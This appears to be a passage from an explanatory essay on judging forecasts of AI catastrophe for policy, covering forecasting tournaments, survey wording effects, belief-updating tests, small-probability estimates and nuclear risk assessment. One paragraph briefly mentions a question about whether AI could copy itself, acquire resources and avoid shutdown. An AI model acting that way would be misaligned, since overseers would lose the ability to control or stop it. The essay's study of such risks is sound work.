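A superforecaster who became certain of AGI by 2070 would therefore still be much less worried than the experts. But the change could matter for policy. If the $200 billion rule removed only a hundredth of the risk, its break-even probability would be 0.45%. An adviser whose estimate rose from 0.225% to 1% would switch from opposing the rule to supporting it.

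Superforecasters have since become more impressed by AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) describes the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a three-year project that regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and the public. In the spring of 2026, superforecasters and experts on the panel forecast when AI would complete software tasks that take a human expert eight hours, with an 80% success rate. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median of 2028 for superforecasters and 2030 for experts, so superforecasters now expect faster progress than experts do on this question.

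Both groups were still too cautious about the near future. They expected the longest such task to rise from 1.5 hours in April to about 3.5 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, before the survey closed, the evaluation group METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes.

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) finds the same pattern over 18 months. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, experts did better, and the leaders of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic. Forecasts are sometimes closer. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast for the top score on a very hard mathematics test was 40%, and the best system scored 40.7%. The largest error was on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, where AI beat the median forecast by 20 percentage points.

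### New estimates of catastrophe

In May and June 2026, LEAP asked about the same kind of catastrophe as the XPT, the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the median expert's probability that AI causes one, depending on how fast AI improves by 2030:

| AI progress by 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
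|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best humans | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The 2% for slow progress is close to the XPT superforecasters' 2.13%, and the 10% for rapid progress is close to the XPT experts' 12%. This suggests that nearly four more years of rapid progress had not made the typical expert much more pessimistic than the XPT's specialists were in 2022. It doesn't show that either XPT group was right, because LEAP's experts are different people who are also giving opinions.

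To combine the two rows into a single probability, an analyst would need the chance of rapid progress. In an earlier LEAP survey, experts predicted that 23% of the panel would say in 2030 that the rapid scenario fitted best. This isn't a 23% chance of rapid progress, because an expert could be certain of that share. The institute changed its report after a reader pointed this out.

LEAP also asked about disasters that people could survive and record. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion of damage by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%, so superforecasters are no longer the less worried group for disasters of this size. Both gave a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happens, will happen by 2031.

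### How to use the records

Records like these justify trusting good forecasters on questions that resolve within a year or two, and usually trusting a group's median more than any one member. They don't yet show whose estimate of extinction to believe. The same is true of AI forecasters' records. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, found no statistically significant difference between a team of ten professionals and a team of the ten best bots. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions, but that researchers still need to learn how this success declines on less traditional ones.

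The next large set of XPT questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists, which superforecasters gave a 1% chance and experts 9%. Once the questions resolve, the institute can check whether people whose eight-year forecasts were accurate hold different views about extinction from people whose three-year forecasts were accurate.

Until then, a government can give some weight to both groups. Suppose again that the $200 billion rule removes only a hundredth of the risk. Its break-even probability is then 0.45%, which lies between the superforecasters' 0.38% and the experts' 3%. If the government treats these two estimates as the only possibilities and takes a weighted average, the result exceeds 0.45% once the experts' figure gets about 3% of the weight. Even if it replaces 0.38% with the 0.088% from the superforecasters with the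 best reciprocal scores, the experts' figure needs only about 12% of the weight.

The government should therefore reject the rule only if it is almost certain that the experts are wrong, and the forecasters' records don't justify that much confidence. It doesn't have to give 3% of the weight to everyone who predicts a high probability of catastrophe. The XPT's experts deserve some weight because they did about as well as the superforecasters on the questions checked so far.

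## Check consistency across questions and over time

Some mistakes in a probability are visible before anyone knows the outcome. One test is coherence. A narrower event can't be more likely than a wider one that contains it, so someone who gives a 5% chance that AI kills everyone by 2050 must give at least 5% for 2100. Another test concerns how estimates change over time. A reasonable person's estimate should move only when new evidence comes in, and nobody should be able to predict that it will rise or fall on average.

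The median forecasts of both XPT groups are coherent, in that each group gave extinction a lower probability than catastrophe and both a higher probability over longer periods. But the groups differed eightfold on extinction, so a coherent estimate can still be badly wrong.

### One survey, three wordings

In the autumn of 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI journals and conferences (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). They asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". They worded the question in three ways, and no respondent saw more than one.

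| Cause named in the question | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

The 100-year limit lowered the mean, as it should. The loss-of-control wording should have lowered it too, because the first question covers loss of control as well as other dangers, such as terrorists using AI. Instead the median doubled and the mean rose by 3.2 percentage points. With samples of this size, chance alone would produce a gap this large between the means less than 1% of the time. The 2022 survey had far fewer respondents but a similar gap, with means of 15.7% and 20.5%.

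Different people answered each version, so this doesn't show that any particular researcher was incoherent. But random groups of this size should hold much the same views on average, so the higher mean for the narrower event was probably not due to chance. At least some researchers would probably have given a higher number if asked the narrower question instead of the wider one. The narrower question names a way for the disaster to happen, which may make the disaster easier to imagine. Researchers might have corrected themselves if they had seen both questions.

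The medians exaggerate the effect because people tend to answer in round numbers, and a small change in opinion can move the middle answer from 5% to 10%. The mean rose by only about a fifth.

Another of the survey's questions, put to almost the same group of people, asked them to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to divide 100% among outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad. On average, they gave 9% to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". This should be higher than their estimates of extinction risk, because the category is broader and assuming such capable machines should raise the risk. Yet the average across the three extinction questions was about 16.5%. Those questions also covered disempowerment, which some respondents may not have considered extremely bad. Otherwise, many of them gave extinction or disempowerment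 a higher probability than the broader category that includes both.

Their forecasts of AI progress were even more sensitive to wording. In the combined forecast, machines had a 50% chance of being able to outperform people at every *task* by 2047, but at every *occupation* only by 2116.

A government shouldn't read much into the difference between 5% and 10% in a survey like this. That difference seldom matters for the $200 billion rule, because every median and mean in the table is far above the break-even probability if the rule removes at least a hundredth of the risk. If the rule removes only a thousandth, the break-even probability is about 4.5%, and a median of 5% is too close to that to rely on.

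### How far an estimate should move

In an essay from May 2023, Carlsmith explains that a reasonable person can predict which way their own estimate will probably go, though people sometimes say otherwise. Only the *average* expected change has to be zero. He borrows an example from Katja Grace, who also led the survey. You are in a boat and think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is one, it has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill you, so your risk of death is 8%. A mile from now, you will pass a sign if there is no waterfall. You expect to see no sign, which would raise your estimate to 10%. But there is a 20% chance that you will see the sign and your estimate will drop to zero, so the average is still 8%.

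Some people who think AI is probably safe should also expect to become somewhat more worried as AGI gets closer, if they expect it to arrive and think it carries a small risk.

The economists Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, turned the rule about averages into a test. They measure movement by squaring each change in a probability *p* and adding up the squares. They measure uncertainty by *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For a reasonable person, over any period,

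expected total squared movement = expected fall in *p*(1 − *p*).

To see why, call the next estimate *q*. Its average must be *p*, so the average of (*q* − *p*)² equals the average of *q*² minus *p*². The average fall from *p*(1 − *p*) to *q*(1 − *q*) is the same. People should therefore change their minds a lot only if they are also becoming more certain.

Someone who starts at 10% has an uncertainty of 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.09. Uncertainty can't fall below zero, so their expected total movement is at most 0.09 over any period. Each change of ten percentage points adds 0.01 to the total. Nine swings between 10% and 20% would add up to 0.09 and leave them at 20%, less certain than when they started.

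One person's record still proves little, because 0.09 is an average over very different possibilities. Suppose someone at 10% will learn the truth all at once. There is a 10% chance that they jump to 100%, a squared movement of 0.81, and a 90% chance that they drop to zero, a squared movement of 0.01. The average is 0.09, though neither outcome produces that amount. Augenblick and Rabin calculate that, from a start of 10%, a single record's total squared movement must exceed about 1.64 to count as unreasonable at the usual 5% level. An expert could make more than 160 ten-point changes before failing. A single record can never fail for moving too little, since some reasonable people will see only evidence that moves them slowly in one direction.

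Good and bad luck tend to cancel out over many people and questions. When Augenblick and Rabin examined more than 3,000 forecasters' estimates for nearly 300 geopolitical events, they found that the estimates moved about 20% more than the fall in uncertainty justified. People whose estimates moved too much on one event tended to have the same problem on others. But in sports betting markets, movement and the fall in uncertainty were nearly equal once Augenblick and Rabin had removed very rapid price changes.

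People also seem to react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found this pattern in an experiment and in betting and financial markets. Most news about AI is probably weak evidence about extinction. If experts react the same way, they will change their estimates too much after a new model or a resignation, and too little after a decisive result about control.

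Nobody has yet run the movement test on a large set of p(doom) figures. The test requires many people to answer the same question repeatedly, which LEAP's panel could do. But the panel's members would all be reacting to the same news, so their errors would cancel out less than errors in forecasts of 300 separate events.

The test also barely responds to changes in small probabilities. A rise from 0.01% to 0.1% is a tenfold increase in the risk, but it adds less than a millionth to the total. Under Carlsmith's rule, which works better here, nobody should think there is more than a 50% chance that their probability will ever double, or more than a 10% chance that it will rise tenfold. A superforecaster at 0.38% should therefore see at most about a 13% chance of ever reaching the AI experts' 3%. The rule also applies to pessimists such as Yampolskiy, who at 99.99% should see at most a 1% chance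 of ever finding evidence that brings him down to 99%.

### Eight weeks of argument

Participants in the XPT had done little to persuade one another, so in April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with fewer people and more time. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes this adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. Eleven participants were sceptics who had put the probability of extinction by AI below 1% in the XPT, and nine of these were superforecasters. The other eleven were worried about AI and were recruited partly through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project.

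The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it, and the median worried participant spent 31. They read background material, argued on an online forum and held video calls in which each had to summarise the other's view. The question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The institute defined such a catastrophe as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

| | Median at start | Median at end | Mean at start | Mean at end |
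|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Worried participants | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |

Some accounts of the study give its result as 25% against 0.1%, which were the figures at the start of the project, and others give the final figures of 20% against 0.12%.

Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six said they did so because of how governments and the public responded to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. One of them dropped from 60% to 30% because a slowdown in AI research now seemed more likely. They seem to have been reacting to evidence, but it came from the news rather than from the sceptics. Both groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding is unlikely to explain their disagreement.

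Small changes of mind are common in adversarial collaborations. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of the scholars surveyed reported that someone had changed their beliefs, 24% reported no change and 41% said it was complicated.

Participants also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would, on average over the possible answers, narrow the 22.7-point gap between a typical pair of opponents by only about 1.2 percentage points. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the worried group's other leading questions were mostly about alignment research, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and AI systems that seek power in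 harmful ways. Learning AI's near-term effect on the economy would not have changed either group's views much.

The two groups agreed much more about the distant future. Both thought AI would probably surpass people at most economically important mental work by 2100. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group a 40% chance, that AI would cause extinction, a huge loss of population or very low well-being within the next thousand years. But the median worried participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic said 2450. Much of the dispute about this century is therefore about speed, which a government could not tell from the 20% and 0.12% estimates alone.

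### An evening at Harvard

Some people's views shifted more in one evening in March 2026 than the sceptics' views had in eight weeks. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed people at Harvard before and after Nate Soares presented his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He spoke for about 13 minutes, then discussed objections with the physicist Greg Kestin and took questions. About 180 people came, and 89 completed both surveys.

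Respondents chose from ranges of probability. The median answer rose from 40–60% to 60–80%, and the mean, calculated from the midpoint of each range, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, six lowered them and 54 did not change their answer. Among the 15 who had previously heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them.

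People who choose to hear a talk with that title are not typical of the public, and some may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker. Respondents also had to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, so their 60–80% isn't comparable with the AI researchers' 5%.

The increase could be a sign of poor reasoning. Everyone knew beforehand which side Soares would take, so they could have allowed for his arguments sounding persuasive. But newcomers may have found the arguments better than they expected, which is a good reason to raise their estimates. We can't distinguish these explanations from one event because the whole audience heard the same talk. If a sceptic's talk lowered similar audiences' estimates just as reliably, that would suggest people were simply moving towards the view of whoever had spoken last.

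### Why individuals changed their figures

Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* put the risk at about 5% in April 2021 and over 10% in May 2022. In a 2023 essay, Carlsmith explains that he had given a 65% chance that the relevant AI systems would exist by 2070, so his 5% implied a risk of only about 8% if they were built. He realised that he would be more frightened than that if he were faced with machines that outperformed people in science and strategy. His estimate was therefore inconsistent with the one he expected to hold later. He accepts that fear can mislead people when a danger feels close, as it does those with a phobia of flying, but he generally trusts his future self because that person will have more evidence.

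The post *My P(doom) is 17.42%* reports a larger revision, also mostly without new evidence. The author had previously used a method that cut an initial risk estimate by more than a factor of ten, and now considers that method completely wrong. Even an estimate stated to two decimal places can therefore change greatly with the choice of method.

Hinton's public estimate has changed little, from about 10% in 2023 to between 10% and 20% in October 2026, according to a column on the Chinese technology site DoNews. But his private impression was above 50% in 2024, and the period he has in mind has changed, so the similar public figures are weak evidence of whether his view has stayed the same. Paul Christiano's recent warning is even harder to compare with his earlier statements, because the "meaningful risk" that Chivers quotes has no number attached.

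### Telling a considered view from a fixed one

An estimate may stay the same because the person who gave it thought carefully or because they ignored new evidence. The AI researchers' answers on extinction barely changed between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, although ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out in between and the forecast date for machines outperforming people at every task moved 13 years earlier. This could be stubbornness, but neither of the extinction questions asked in both years had a deadline, and a researcher might reasonably think the danger is the same whenever such machines arrive.

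Forecasters can show the difference by saying in advance what would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a sceptic who puts the risk at 1% and sees a 20% chance of some warning sign by 2030. The sceptic would raise the estimate to 3.37% if the sign appeared and lower it to 0.41% if it didn't. These numbers are coherent, because 20% of 3.37% plus 80% of 0.41% is about 1%.

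They also matter for the $200 billion rule. If the rule removes a hundredth of the risk, it breaks even at a 0.45% probability of catastrophe, so this adviser supports it today but will probably oppose it in 2030. If the sign hasn't appeared by then and the adviser still says 1%, the government can ask what other evidence has kept the estimate up.

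## Check whether small probabilities mean anything

The figure of 1 in 30 million, at which the $200 billion rule would be a waste of money, comes from a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute ran alongside the XPT. The institute first asked 912 college graduates for percentages, and their median answers were 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction by AI. It then asked people from the same sample to complete the phrase "1 in X", after showing them about ten events with known probabilities, including death by lightning (1 in 300,000 over a lifetime) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Their median answers were 1 in 15 million for extinction and 1 in 30 million for extinction by AI.

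The AI estimate fell by a factor of 600,000, although nobody had told the respondents anything new about AI. At 2%, the rule would have an expected benefit of about $8.8 trillion, so the same people's answers would justify the rule in one format but not in the other. The median for AI changed much less as a share of the median for all causes, from 40% in the first survey to 50% in the second.

Both formats probably pulled answers towards the numbers people had in front of them. Someone who thinks extinction by AI is barely possible may write 1% or 2% when asked for a percentage, because few people think of writing 0.0001%. A list of rare events pushes answers down instead. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the institute's research director, described a follow-up in which the institute removed the rarest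 events from the list and several people chose the lowest number left. Karger said they may be bad at judging small probabilities, or may just have been trying to say that the risk is very low. The second survey changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so we can't tell how much each change affected the answers.

As of September 2024, the institute had not tried the second format on experts or superforecasters. The effect should be smaller for them, since most of the experts already had a view and superforecasters regularly work with probabilities. But a much smaller effect would still matter. A tenfold reduction would lower the superforecasters' estimate from 0.38% to 0.038%, just under the 0.045% at which the rule breaks even. The AI experts' 3% would have to fall by a factor of about 67 to reach that threshold.

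### How people judge rare events

In *The coexistence of overestimation and underweighting of rare events*, Barron and Yechiam (2009) found that people overestimated the probability of a rare event when asked how likely it was. When the same people chose repeatedly and learned from the results, they acted as if the event was less likely than it was. Barron and Yechiam also found that just after a suicide bombing, people thought the risk had gone down but behaved more cautiously. This is a further reason not to infer a person's p(doom) from what they do.

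Breaking a risk into parts can also distort how people judge it. People judge an outcome less likely once they learn the probability of each separate route to it, which psychologists call the Unlikelihood Effect. If an adviser lists ten independent ways for AI to cause a catastrophe and gives each 0.5%, the total is about 4.9%, but a listener may think the risk is about 0.5%. *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect* (Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves, 2024) reanalysed the original experiments and found that a small group of people who gave extremely low answers accounted for much of the effect, so most listeners may add up the routes fairly well. Naming a route without giving its probability can instead make the outcome seem more likely, as apparently happened when the survey of AI researchers mentioned loss of control.

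Comparisons with known risks sometimes help people estimate small probabilities. During the interview, Karger asked the host, Luisa Rodriguez, for the chance that an American dies from a bee or wasp sting. Rodriguez guessed less than 1 in a million. After hearing the figure for lightning, Rodriguez reasoned that stings probably kill more people and raised the guess to 1 in 70,000. The answer is around 1 in 50,000. The comparison worked because stings and lightning are similar enough to compare, but nobody knows which known risk is similar to extinction by AI.

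Karger also described an experiment, led by the forecasting researcher Pavel Atanasov, that compares ways of asking about low and middling probabilities. With a few hundred participants so far, some ways had produced more accurate answers than others, but Karger did not yet know whether the result would hold up.

A government can make the task easier by asking advisers to compare the risk with a run of coin flips instead of giving a number. The rule's break-even probability of 1 in 2,200 is slightly lower than the chance of eleven heads in a row with a fair coin. A probability of 3% is about five heads in a row, 0.38% is about eight, and 1 in 30 million is about 25. An adviser who only has to say whether AI catastrophe is more likely than eleven heads in a row doesn't have to choose between 1 in a million and 1 in 30 million. The eleven heads could become an anchor too, so it would be sensible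 to ask some advisers about eight heads and others about fifteen, and check whether their answers are consistent.

### How many forecasts expose an exaggeration

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that it would take far too long for scores to reveal that a forecaster habitually exaggerates small risks. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event. One always reports it. The other reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower, even if it is one in a million, and otherwise reports the truth. The two answer different sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100%. Each would have to make about a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic score, or about a trillion under the Brier score, for the accurate forecaster to have a 95% chance of scoring better.

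The numbers are so large because the forecasters differ on only one question in a hundred, and then only slightly, so luck on the other questions hides the difference. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that nobody can detect a forecaster who systematically overestimates rare risks. Their figures are orders of magnitude that leave out constant factors. Including those factors would raise the hundred million to about two billion.

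But the result depends on the design of the test. If both forecasters answer the *same* questions, they get identical scores wherever they agree, and luck on those questions cancels out. Call the lowest probability that the cautious forecaster will give *ε*. On questions whose true probability is spread evenly between 0 and *ε*, the accurate forecaster's lead in the logarithmic score averages about *ε*/4 per question, with a variance that is also about *ε*/4. For a 95% chance of being ahead, the average lead has to be 1.645 standard errors above zero. The number of questions needed is therefore about

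1.645² × (*ε*/4) ÷ (*ε*/4)² ≈ 11/*ε*.

With a floor of 1%, this is about 1,100 questions. If the questions are spread over all probabilities, only a share *ε* of them is useful, so the number needed rises to 11/*ε*², or about 110,000. The same method gives the other figures in the table.

| Design of the test | Logarithmic score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Different questions, all probabilities, 1% floor | 2 billion | 2 trillion |
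| Same questions, all probabilities, 1% floor | 100,000 | 80,000 |
| Same questions, all truly below 1%, 1% floor | 1,000 | 800 |
| Same questions, all truly below one in a million, one-in-a-million floor | 10 million | 8 million |

A thousand questions are roughly enough in the third row because, if the true probabilities average 0.5%, about five of the thousand events will happen, while the cautious forecaster's answers imply ten. The Brier score's large disadvantage also disappears once the forecasters answer the same questions.

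Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore right about ordinary track records but wrong that no test could expose the error. An organiser who collected a thousand unlikely and unrelated events could catch a forecaster who never gives a probability below 1%. Catching one who never goes below the rule's break-even probability of 1 in 2,200 would take about 24,000 events less likely than that, whereas the XPT had 172 questions of all kinds. Such a test would be impractical for one-in-a-million risks.

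Researchers can score answers to Karger's questions about lightning and bee stings immediately, because they already know the frequencies. Someone who does well on these questions has shown that they can handle small probabilities, but not that they know anything about AI.

### When the argument may be wrong

However skilled a forecaster is with small numbers, the argument behind a very low estimate may be mistaken, as with the adviser's 1 in 30 million. Ord and colleagues put this in a formula, with *X* for the catastrophe and *A* for the argument being sound:

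P(*X*) = P(*X*|*A*) P(*A*) + P(*X*|not *A*) P(not *A*).

In their example, a report puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion. There is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the report contains a serious flaw, and if it does, the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand. The formula then gives a total risk of just over one in a million.

The chance of a flaw is probably higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones, and a paper can be badly wrong without being retracted. In hospitals, where mistakes can kill, about 1–2% of drug doses are wrong. Experts can also leave something out of a model they otherwise understand. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had ignored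 the reactions of one form of lithium.

Ord and colleagues' main example is the fear that particle colliders might destroy the Earth. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) opened at Brookhaven in New York, physicists considered whether it could create a "strangelet", a clump of exotic matter that would convert everything it touched. They pointed out that cosmic rays cause similar collisions throughout the universe, yet the stars are still there. One analysis concluded, in about 30 steps, that the risk was below 2 in a billion per year. If each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the estimated risk.

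The argument did have a flaw, and when RHIC was switched on, nobody knew the flaw was harmless. Five years later, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that nobody could ever observe that the Earth had been destroyed, so its survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. They corrected for this and found an even lower risk, less than one in a trillion per year.

A safety claim is much more reliable when several independent arguments support it. The later safety report for the Large Hadron Collider argued that any black holes it made would decay. If they did not decay, they should keep their electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have produced black holes like them that stopped inside the Earth without destroying it. If they were stable and neutral, any that could swallow the Earth quickly would have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. All three arguments would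 have to fail before there was any danger. An adviser who thinks AI is safe for three unrelated reasons deserves more trust than one who relies on a single reason.

Allowing for a flawed argument raises an estimate that is close to zero, because nearly every alternative is higher, and lowers one that is close to 100%. If there is a 1% chance that Yampolskiy's reasons for 99.99% are wrong, and the risk would be 20% in that case, he should say about 99.2%. With a moderate estimate, a flawed argument could just as easily have overstated the risk as understated it, and the correction is small anyway. If an adviser says 3%, and there is a 1% chance that the argument is flawed and a 5% risk if it is, the corrected estimate is 3.02%.

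Another objection is that this would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. Ord and colleagues reply that *not* dropping it seems just as likely to end the world, so the two possibilities cancel out. This reply doesn't work for AI, because people have described ways building it could kill everyone.

The formula also limits how precise an estimate can be. If an argument has a 1% chance of being flawed, and the risk would be anywhere from 0 to 20% if it were, the possible flaw adds between 0 and 0.2 percentage points to the estimate. An adviser relying on that argument has no basis for distinguishing a risk of 0.38% from one of 0.45%. Yet if the rule removes only a hundredth of the risk, it passes at one of those figures and fails at the other.

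### A limit is not an estimate

In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003), the physicist Adrian Kent points out a different mistake in the collider reports. They gave upper limits on the risk, not estimates of it. The survival of the stars shows that the risk can't be above a certain level, but the risk could still be zero. Kent thinks anyone who relies on a limit alone should ask whether they would go ahead if the risk were exactly that high.

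By this test, the limits were not reassuring. The main one put the chance that the collider would destroy the Earth at no more than 2 in 100 million over RHIC's ten-year life. With six billion people then alive, that allows for 120 expected deaths, and Kent doubts that any government would have approved an experiment certain to kill 120 people. The physicists who calculated this limit wrote that the collider could safely run for 500 million years, but 2 in 100 million per decade adds up to 100% over that time, so the limit couldn't rule out the Earth's destruction. Another group described a limit of about 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". They withdrew the remark after Kent criticised it, but the US government had already authorised the experiment, partly on the basis of their original report.

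Kent objected that people with no training in risk had decided for themselves how small was small enough, after seeing the result. He did not claim that RHIC was dangerous, and the physicists also had theoretical reasons to think a disaster impossible, which may well have been sufficient. He wanted society to agree on an acceptable risk beforehand, and to involve experts with no stake in the experiment. The same objection applies to an AI company that estimates the danger of its own model and then calls it acceptable.

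Kent also traced a precise number that seems to have had no basis. Arthur Compton, a leader of the wartime atomic bomb project, reportedly said he would have stopped the first test if the chance of a global catastrophe had been above three in a million, and that the calculations came out slightly lower. Kent found nothing in the scientists' analysis that could have produced that figure. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, thought Compton had made it up and that it was far too high.

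### Whether rare-event forecasting can be taught

If people judge small probabilities badly, training might help, as it does with ordinary forecasts, but the statistician and former trader Nassim Taleb thinks this wouldn't solve the main problem. In *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020) called superforecasting a "masquerade" when used for extreme risks. A quantity is fat-tailed when a few extreme cases make up most of the total, as with deaths in pandemics and wars. Forecasters in tournaments usually predict whether something will exceed a threshold, but not how far beyond it the loss might go.

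*The Probability Conflation* (Taleb, Richman and colleagues, 2023) shows that the expected loss from events above a threshold is the threshold times the probability of exceeding it, plus a term for how far losses go past the threshold. That second term can be much larger than the first. Suppose two diseases each have a 1% chance of killing more than a million people. Beyond a million, each doubling of the death toll cuts the chance of exceeding it to an eighth for the first disease (a tail exponent of 3) and to about half for the second (an exponent of 1.1). A perfect forecaster would give 1% for both diseases, but the expected deaths from outbreaks that kill more than a million are 15,000 for the first and 110,000 for the second.

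This is a serious objection to using LEAP's question about disasters that kill at least 50 people, where the toll could be 60 or 60 million. It matters much less for extinction, because the number of deaths can't go any higher. A probability estimate that is ten times too high then makes the expected loss only ten times too high.

Tetlock, Lu and Mellers replied in *False Dichotomy Alert* that superforecasting was never meant to measure extreme risks. American intelligence agencies wanted better answers to questions that would resolve soon, and the organisers chose events that experts thought had a 10% to 90% chance of happening. Tetlock and colleagues concede that they have good statistical reasons to expect the benefit of their training to shrink towards zero as events become rarer. When they wrote, nobody had tested whether the training could produce teams that handle extreme risks well,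 and neither side knew at what point it would stop helping.

Hypothetical curves in their paper, roughly based on tournament results, suggest a further limit. The curves show how many false alarms forecasters would raise to catch a given share of real threats.

| Share of real threats caught | False alarms, superforecasters | False alarms, regular forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16% | 31% |
| 84% | 50% | 67% |
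| 99% | 90% | 96% |

Superforecasters halve the number of false alarms if a government is content to catch half of the threats, but their skill makes little difference if it must catch every one (the bottom row of the table).

Taleb's alternative is precaution. A passenger who doubts the pilot's skill gets off the plane without working out the odds of a crash. For dangers that multiply and threaten everyone, such as pandemics, Taleb and colleagues want evidence that something is harmless before people go ahead with it. Tetlock and colleagues answer that this only leaves the probabilities unstated. Without some judgment of how likely a worst case is, anyone with a frightening story could veto genetically modified crops or the Large Hadron Collider. Taleb accepts that some alarms are frivolous, so he too needs a way to recognise them. Excluding dangers that can't multiply removes some, but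 not the strangelet, a hypothetical particle that some people feared the collider would create and that would have spread through the whole planet. Physicists dismissed that danger because they thought it extremely unlikely.

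## Compare with nuclear and engineering practice

Nuclear engineers once had to estimate the chance of a disaster without any past disasters to count, much as AI researchers do now. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* describes a 1957 poll in which experts put the chance of a major accident near one in a million per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year), while admitting that nobody could know. Their estimate was as much a hunch as any p(doom). Twenty-five years later, US regulators were using calculated accident probabilities to review licences and decide what to inspect. The main change in that time was that engineers had learned to break an accident into parts they could test.

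### How a fault tree works

Nuclear engineers use probabilistic risk assessment, which relies on two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with something going wrong, such as a burst pipe, and branches according to whether each safety system works or fails. A fault tree starts with a system failure and traces it back to the component failures that could have caused it.

Suppose a reactor loses its normal cooling once every ten years and has three backup pumps, each of which fails to start once in 100 tries. Any one pump can cool the core, so it melts only if the first *and* second *and* third pumps fail. Engineers call this an AND gate and multiply the probabilities, so the chance that all three fail is 1/100 × 1/100 × 1/100, or one in a million. With one loss of cooling every ten years, the chance of a meltdown is 1 in 10 million per year.

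Engineers can get this number without observing a meltdown. If they test each pump 10,000 times, they will see about 100 failures of each, enough to measure its failure rate well. The chance that all three pumps fail together even once during those tests is about 1%.

But multiplying the probabilities assumes that the failures are independent. Suppose the pumps' cables all run through the same tray, and a fire burns through it in one of every 1,000 losses of cooling. Each such fire disables all three pumps, so the chance of a meltdown after a loss of cooling rises from one in a million to about one in 1,000. Adding a fourth pump would hardly lower that chance if its cables ran through the same tray.

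Something similar happened in March 1975, when a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama disabled safety systems that were supposed to back each other up, partly because the plant had violated the rules for keeping cables apart (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978, *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*). After five and a half hours, the last four pressure relief valves failed together because they shared an air supply that had run out. The staff kept the core cool with a pump meant for another purpose until they could repair the valves.

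Analysts later treated the valve failures as random and calculated a 63% chance that they would have happened sooner. Lewis and colleagues pointed out that, by this reasoning, a car that has gone 250 miles on a full tank has a 15% chance of going 500 miles on the next.

### The Reactor Safety Study

Those analysts were working on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC's) *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), the first full risk assessment of nuclear power plants. The Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, had started the study in 1972, and the new NRC took it over. According to *The Reactor Safety Study*, a short history by NRC historian Thomas Wellock, some officials wanted to use fault trees to prove that reactors were safe.

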